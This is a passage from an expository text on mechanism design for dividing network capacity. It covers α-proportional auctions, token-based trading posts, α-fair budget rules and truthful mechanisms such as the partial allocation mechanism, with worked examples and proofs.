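As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss vanishes and the rule approaches a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder takes the link and tied bidders share it equally. However, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the price of anarchy at $\alpha=0$ can be $n/2$ for $n$ users.

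In one example, each of $n$ users gets a utility of $nx$ from a share $x$ of the link, up to a share of $1/n$, and a utility of 1 beyond that. An equal division gives everyone 1, for a total utility of $n$. If two users bid 1 and the rest bid 0, those two get half the link each and the total utility is 2.

This is an equilibrium if each winner pays the whole bid of 1, since an excluded user who joined the tie would pay 1 for a share worth 1. It is not an equilibrium if winners pay the price times their share, as in the rest of the family, because a third user could then join and pay 1/3 for a third of the link, which is worth 1.

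The jump remains with a single unit price, as a different example shows. Suppose two users have the utility $x$ and bid 1 each, while each of 98 others values the first thousandth of the link at 1/3 and any further capacity at nothing. If one of the 98 joined the tie, that user would get a third of the link and pay 1/3, exactly what the share is worth to them, so they gain nothing by joining. Total utility at this equilibrium is 1, while the best possible total is about 33.6.

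The excluded users want only a small share of the link, which nobody can buy at $\alpha=0$ because each user gets nothing, an equal share or everything. For any positive $\alpha$, a slightly lower bid buys a small share at the going price, so these users would get what they need. But very small values of $\alpha$ require very precise bids. At $\alpha=0.01$, bidding 1% more than another user gives 2.7 times that user's share.

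### Revenue and learning

The five outcomes below are for the users with utilities $4\sqrt x$ and $2\sqrt x$.

| Mechanism | First user's rate | Price per unit, first and second user | Revenue | Aggregate utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, price takers | 0.8 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Kelly, price-anticipating users | 0.61 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.38 |
| VCG | 0.8 | 1.38 and 2.11 | 1.53 | 4.47 |
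| VCG–Kelly with logarithms | 0.8 | 0.90 and 2.00 | 1.12 | 4.47 |
| α-proportional, $\alpha=1/4$ | 0.68 | 1.58 and 1.58 | 1.58 | 4.43 |

The α-proportional mechanism collects slightly more than VCG in this example. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it collects at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of VCG's revenue if there are two users or if all utilities are straight lines. The proof for straight lines uses the fact that VCG gives the link to the user with the highest value per unit and charges the second-highest value. The user with the second-highest value has at most half the link at equilibrium, so by the stopping condition their value is at most $(1+\alpha)p$. With $n$ identical users, the mechanism collects at least $(n-1)/(n-1+\alpha)$ of VCG's revenue, or 97% for ten users at $\alpha=1/4$. Caragiannis and colleagues give no constant lower bound for three or more users whose concave utilities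 differ.

In an experiment on convergence to the equilibrium, simulated users learned to bid with Hedge, an algorithm that gradually favours the bids that would have done best in earlier rounds. A second experiment compared aggregate utility at different values of $\alpha$.

When all users' utilities came from the same distribution, $\alpha$ made almost no difference to average aggregate utility. It mattered when one user valued capacity at least nine times as much as anyone else. In that case, with ten users and linear utilities, the average was 0.92 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.50 at $\alpha=1$. The best possible was between 0.9 and 1.

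That comparison probably overstates the advantage. Every equilibrium of the Kelly mechanism achieves at least 3/4, well above the observed average of 0.50, so those users were not playing the equilibrium on average. Early rounds of learning may be one cause. Coarse bids may be another, since the convergence experiment used steps of 0.01 and the equilibrium bids add up to less than 0.1.

### The mechanisms side by side

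The guarantees in this table are for one link and users without budget limits.

| Mechanism | Bid | Payment | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | A whole utility function | The loss caused to others | All, if users are truthful | Reports are too long |
| VCG–Kelly | One number | The same loss, measured by proxies | All, if enough users compete | Bluffs; unequal unit prices |
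| ESPA | One number | An integral over the user's own bid | All, with protection against bluffs | Larger users pay less per unit |
| Kelly | One number | The bid | 3/4 | Large users hold back |
| Sanghavi–Hajek | One number | The bid | 7/8 for two users | Only 1/3 of liquid welfare with budgets |
| α-proportional | One number | One price times the share | $(1+2\sqrt\alpha)/(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$ | Shares very sensitive to bids at small $\alpha$ |

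Caragiannis and colleagues leave two cases open for the α-proportional mechanism: users with limited budgets, and feasible regions more general than a single link, which would include networks.

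## How close do sharing games without money come to proportional fairness?

In the games so far, users paid with real money. But a company that divides capacity among its own teams may not want to charge them. The operator can instead give every user the same budget of tokens that are worth nothing outside the game.

As in a Fisher market, users gain nothing by saving tokens, so two users may each bid one token for a link even if it is worth much more to one of them. The operator therefore cannot use the bids to maximise aggregate utility. Researchers instead compare the outcomes of token games with the highest possible Nash welfare, which does not require measuring users' utilities in a common unit. If each user has a fixed route and a utility proportional to their rate, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is the proportionally fair one.

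### The trading post

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the standard token game, the *trading post*, in 1977. Each user splits a budget of 1 among the links and gets a share of each link in proportion to their bid there, as in the Kelly mechanism. Users then send at the smallest rate they get along their route.

In the two-link network, each short-route user bids their whole one-token budget on the only link they need. The long-route user's rate is the smaller of their shares on the two links, so they do best by bidding half a token on each. Each link then receives 1.5 tokens, and the rates are 1/3 for the long-route user and 2/3 for each short-route user, which are the proportionally fair rates. When users with logarithmic utilities paid real money, the long-route user got 0.414.

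The result does not depend on the network's symmetry. If the links have capacities of 1 and 2, the long-route user bids 0.732 on the smaller link and 0.268 on the larger, and receives 0.423 units on each, which is again the proportionally fair rate.

To see why, let $p_l$ be the number of tokens bid per unit of capacity on link $l$. A user who gets the same rate $x_r$ on every link of the route bids $p_lx_r$ on each. These bids add up to 1, so

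$$x_r\sum_{l\in r}p_l = 1,$$

which is the optimality condition for proportional fairness with equal weights. Users still affect prices, but they can no longer profit from doing so. To get a higher rate, a user would have to bid more on every link of the route, and there are no tokens left.

Brânzei and colleagues proved that this works whenever at least two users need each link and every link has a positive price at the proportionally fair allocation. If some link has a price of zero, the game has no equilibrium.

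### Links with spare capacity

As in the game with real money, users keep lowering their bids on a link with spare capacity but cannot settle at zero. Brânzei and colleagues solve this by setting a small minimum bid $\Delta$, below which a user gets no share of the link.

Suppose two users cross both a link of capacity 1 and a link of capacity 2, and a third user crosses only the smaller link. Proportional fairness gives everyone 1/3. With a minimum bid of 0.01, the first two users bid 0.01 on the larger link and 0.99 on the smaller. They get 0.332 each, and the third user gets 0.336.

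With $m$ links, a minimum bid $\Delta$ below $\varepsilon/m^2$ keeps Nash welfare within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the maximum. This is because, at equilibrium, a user bids more than the minimum only on links that limit their rate, so they waste at most $(m-1)\Delta$ tokens. Each user's rate is therefore within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of $1/q_r$, the rate that one token could buy at the route price $q_r$.

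The second step uses the dual problem's upper bound on the sum of logarithms. Since $n$ users spend $n$ tokens in total, the bound simplifies to $\sum_r \log(1/q_r)$, so no feasible allocation can have a larger product of rates than the rates $1/q_r$ that users could buy with their tokens. The users' actual rates are almost as high as these.

Plaut closed the remaining gap by letting users place a special bid, which uses no tokens, to request a link if nobody bids tokens on it. If nobody does, each user who placed the special bid gets as much of the link as they have on a link they bid tokens on. If these requests exceed the link's capacity, all of those users lose everything they have on every link. This penalty never applies at equilibrium, because a user left with nothing could do better by bidding a few tokens on each link. The game always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium maximises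 Nash welfare exactly.

### Asking users what they need

An operator could instead ask users to report their preferences, calculate the market equilibrium with equal budgets, and allocate the capacity accordingly. If users report honestly, this gives the proportionally fair allocation. Brânzei and colleagues call this the Fisher market mechanism and showed that it can do far worse than the trading post when users need several goods together.

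In the two-link network, suppose both short-route users falsely claim to need both links. The operator sees three identical users and gives each of them a third of both links. If one short-route user reports truthfully instead, everyone still gets a third, because all three users compete for that user's link. Nobody gains by changing their report, so the false reports are an equilibrium, with Nash welfare 37% below its maximum. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium here, but nothing leads the users to choose it.

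The loss grows with the number of users. If $n$ users each need a different link, but all claim to need every link equally, each gets $1/n$ of the link it needs instead of all of it. Brânzei and colleagues proved that no equilibrium loses more than this factor of $n$.

In the trading post, a user must spend tokens to make a false claim. If the same $n$ users spread their budgets evenly over all the links, each again gets $1/n$ of the link they need. But any of them could get more than half of that link by moving their whole budget to it, so spreading budgets evenly is not an equilibrium.

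### Goods that can replace one another

Users with a choice of routes may be able to replace capacity on one link with capacity on another. The trading post then no longer gives exactly the proportionally fair allocation, but Brânzei and colleagues proved that it achieves at least half the maximum Nash welfare for all concave utilities, provided that at least two users want each good.

Their proof compares a user's equilibrium bids with one alternative. Let every link have capacity 1, let $x^*$ be the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, and let $p_l$ be the total bids on link $l$ at equilibrium. Suppose user $r$ switched to bids $b_l$ that buy the bundle $x^*_r$ shrunk by a factor $\beta$. To hold the fraction $x^*_{rl}/\beta$ of link $l$, the user must supply that fraction of the bids there, which now total at most $p_l+b_l$. The user's bids add up to 1, so

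$$\beta \le \sum_l x^*_{rl}(p_l+b_l) \le 1+\sum_l x^*_{rl}\,p_l.$$

If $\beta$ is at least 1, concavity implies that the shrunken bundle gives the user at least $1/\beta$ of the full bundle's utility. If $\beta$ is below 1, the user can obtain more than $x^*_r$. The user cannot gain by switching from the equilibrium, so the ratio of their utility at $x^*$ to their utility at equilibrium is at most $1+\sum_l x^*_{rl}\,p_l$.

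The shares of each link add up to at most 1 and the prices add up to $n$ tokens, so these ratios sum to at most $2n$ over all $n$ users. Their average is therefore at most 2, and so is their geometric mean, which is the ratio of the two Nash welfares.

In the worst case, the maximum Nash welfare is somewhere between 1.445 and 2 times what the game achieves. In the example that gives the lower figure, about 37% of the users each want a single good. Each of the other users can secure a favourite good with a few tokens, and spends the rest on the first group's goods, which are worth almost nothing to them. Each user in the first group then gets only about 37% of the good they want, and Nash welfare falls to 69% of its maximum. With real money, the other users would have kept their cash instead of buying goods they hardly value.

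Feeding America, a US charity, already uses tokens on a large scale. It gives each food bank tokens in proportion to the population it serves, and the food banks bid them in auctions for donations, which go to the highest bidder. In *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding*, Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024) modelled food banks that divide what they win among the people they serve. Under every auction of this type that they considered, the loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit, however the charity allocates the tokens. A trading post with the charity's current token budgets loses at most a factor of 2. However, the model treats donations as divisible, while the food banks bid for truckloads.

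### Changing the budget rule

Plaut also found a way to reach other α-fair allocations with tokens. Users split each link in proportion to their bids as before, but user $r$'s bids $b_{rl}$ must now satisfy

$$\sum_l b_{rl}^{\,\alpha} \le 1.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the limit is the ordinary budget. At $\alpha=2$ it applies to the sum of the squares of a user's bids, so in the two-link network the long-route user can bid 0.707 on each link, while each short-route user can still bid only 1. The long-route user gets $0.707/1.707 = 0.414$, which is the α-fair rate at $\alpha=2$. Squaring favours users who spread their bids over many links.

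The earlier argument explains why this works in general. A user who gets the rate $x_r$ on every link bids $p_lx_r$ on each, and the new limit gives

$$x_r^{-\alpha} = \sum_{l\in r}p_l^{\,\alpha}.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the α-fair objective, so the numbers $p_l^{\,\alpha}$ are the links' shadow prices for that objective. Plaut proved that, with his special bid for free links, every equilibrium is α-fair for every positive $\alpha$. He used a different game to reach max–min fairness and left open whether any game can reach maximum total traffic.

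### When lying pays

Under a *truthful* or *strategyproof* rule, as under VCG, an honest report is best for each user whatever the others say.

Plaut proved that no truthful rule can always choose the proportionally fair allocation, even when users report only which links they need. His example has five users and seven links. Users 1, 2 and 3 share a link of capacity 2. Each of them also shares one link of capacity 1 with user 4 and another with user 5. If everyone is honest, proportional fairness gives 0.6 to each of users 1 to 3 and 0.4 to each of users 4 and 5.

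Now suppose user 4 falsely claims to need the large link too. That link is then congested, and everyone's rate becomes 0.5. Users 1 to 3 slow down, which frees capacity on the links user 4 really needs. The same lie works against every other α-fair rule except max–min fairness, which Plaut showed a truthful rule can achieve.

Lying can also benefit a participant when goods can replace one another. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with two machines. Ann values time on the old machine at half as much as time on the new one, and Ben values it at a quarter as much. Proportional fairness gives Ann the old machine and a quarter of the new one, worth 0.75 to her. If she claims to value the old machine only slightly more than Ben does, she gets it and nearly 3/8 of the new one, worth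 almost 0.875 to her, a gain of about 17%.

Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, note that under proportional fairness, a user who values a bundle at the sum of the goods' separate values can at most double their utility by lying about their preferences. To lie well, a user would also need to know a good deal about the others' preferences.

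### Withholding capacity

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, made honesty the best policy by throwing some of the capacity away. Their *partial allocation mechanism* has three steps:

1. Calculate the proportionally fair allocation $x^*$ from the users' reports.
2. For each user $r$, calculate the proportionally fair allocation $x^{-r}$ that the others would have without $r$.
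3. Give user $r$ only a fraction $f_r$ of their bundle in $x^*$, where

$$f_r = \frac{\prod_{s\ne r}u_s(x^*)}{\prod_{s\ne r}u_s(x^{-r})}.$$

The fraction is small when the user's presence greatly reduces the others' utilities. In the two-link network, each short-route user gets two thirds of a link when the long-route user is present and a whole link otherwise, so the long-route user keeps $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of their bundle. Removing one short-route user would change the long-route user's share from 1/3 to 1/2 and the other short-route user's share from 2/3 to 1/2. The product of those shares would rise from 2/9 to 1/4, so a short-route user keeps $(2/9)/(1/4) = 8/9$ of their bundle.

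| | Proportionally fair rate | Fraction kept | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-route user | 0.333 | 4/9 | 0.148 |
| Each short-route user | 0.667 | 8/9 | 0.593 |

The mechanism leaves 26% of each link idle, and Nash welfare is 29% below its maximum.

Honesty is best because user $r$'s final utility is

$$f_r\,u_r(x^*) = \frac{\prod_s u_s(x^*)}{\prod_{s\ne r}u_s(x^{-r})}.$$

User $r$'s report cannot change the denominator. The numerator is the product of everyone's utilities, which the operator maximises if user $r$ reports the truth. In logarithms, this is the VCG mechanism with payment $-\log f_r$, except that the user loses capacity instead of paying money.

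The proof requires that a fraction $f$ of a bundle gives a fraction $f$ of its utility. This holds for utilities that double when the whole bundle doubles, whether the goods replace one another or, like links on a route, are useful only together. Cole and colleagues also cover utilities such as $\sqrt{x}$, for which the mechanism gives the user a fraction $f^2$ of the bundle. The mechanism does not cover $\log(1+x)$ or a telephone call that needs a minimum rate, because the effect of withholding a given fraction then depends on the size of the bundle.

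Every user keeps at least $1/e$, or 37%, of their proportionally fair utility. This follows from the percentage test. If user $r$ leaves, that user's change is −100%, so the others' percentage gains $d_s$ can add up to at most 100%. The fraction kept is $1/\prod_{s\neq r}(1+d_s)$, which is smallest when the other $n-1$ users gain equally. It is then

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big)^{-(n-1)},$$

which is 1/2 for two users, 4/9 for three and just above $1/e$ for very many.

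The worst case arises in an ordinary setting. If 100 identical users share a single link, each keeps only 37% of a fair share, although dividing the link equally would also be truthful and would waste nothing. Brânzei and colleagues object that the mechanism cannot be used in many real settings because it has to discard goods.

### How much waste is necessary?

Cole and colleagues proved that when goods can replace one another, no truthful rule without payments can guarantee all $n$ users more than $(n+1)/(2n)$ of their proportionally fair utility. This limit is 3/4 for two users and approaches 1/2 as the number of users grows.

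The guarantee improves when many users compete for each good. For users whose values for different goods add up, Cole and colleagues designed another truthful mechanism, which gives each user part of just one good. If every good would cost at least $k$ tokens in a market where each user has one token, all users get at least $k/(k+1)$ of their proportionally fair utility, or about 91% when $k = 10$. The mechanism was motivated by the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

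A mechanism can also waste less if it leaves users some incentive to lie. For goods whose values add up, Bei and colleagues adjust the partial allocation mechanism with a number $c$ between 0 and 1. Lying can then raise a user's utility by at most a factor of $2^{1-c}$, and everyone keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of their proportionally fair utility. At $c=1/2$, lying raises a user's utility by at most 41%, and everyone keeps at least 61% of their proportionally fair utility. No deterministic rule with the same limit on the gain from lying can guarantee everyone more than 71%.

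Zeng and colleagues train a neural network to adjust the proportionally fair allocation so as to maximise average Nash welfare while keeping the average gain from lying below a chosen limit. They prove that the network's performance carries over from its training examples to new cases, with an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. But the method limits only the average gain, so a user may still gain a lot by lying in a particular case.

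If the operator can observe how much value each user gets, it could also collect the value that the partial allocation mechanism destroys. In *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees*, Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák (2024) charge users a percentage of the value they get. In the two-link network, the long-route user would keep the full third of each link and pay 5/9 of its value as a fee. Users then do best by reporting honestly and no capacity sits idle, but their profits are no higher than under the partial allocation mechanism.

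Dobzinski and colleagues also proved a converse. If users' values can be any positive numbers and the rule can choose among at least three outcomes, a truthful rule with percentage fees must maximise some weighted version of Nash welfare. Kevin Roberts proved the corresponding result for ordinary payments, where a truthful rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities.
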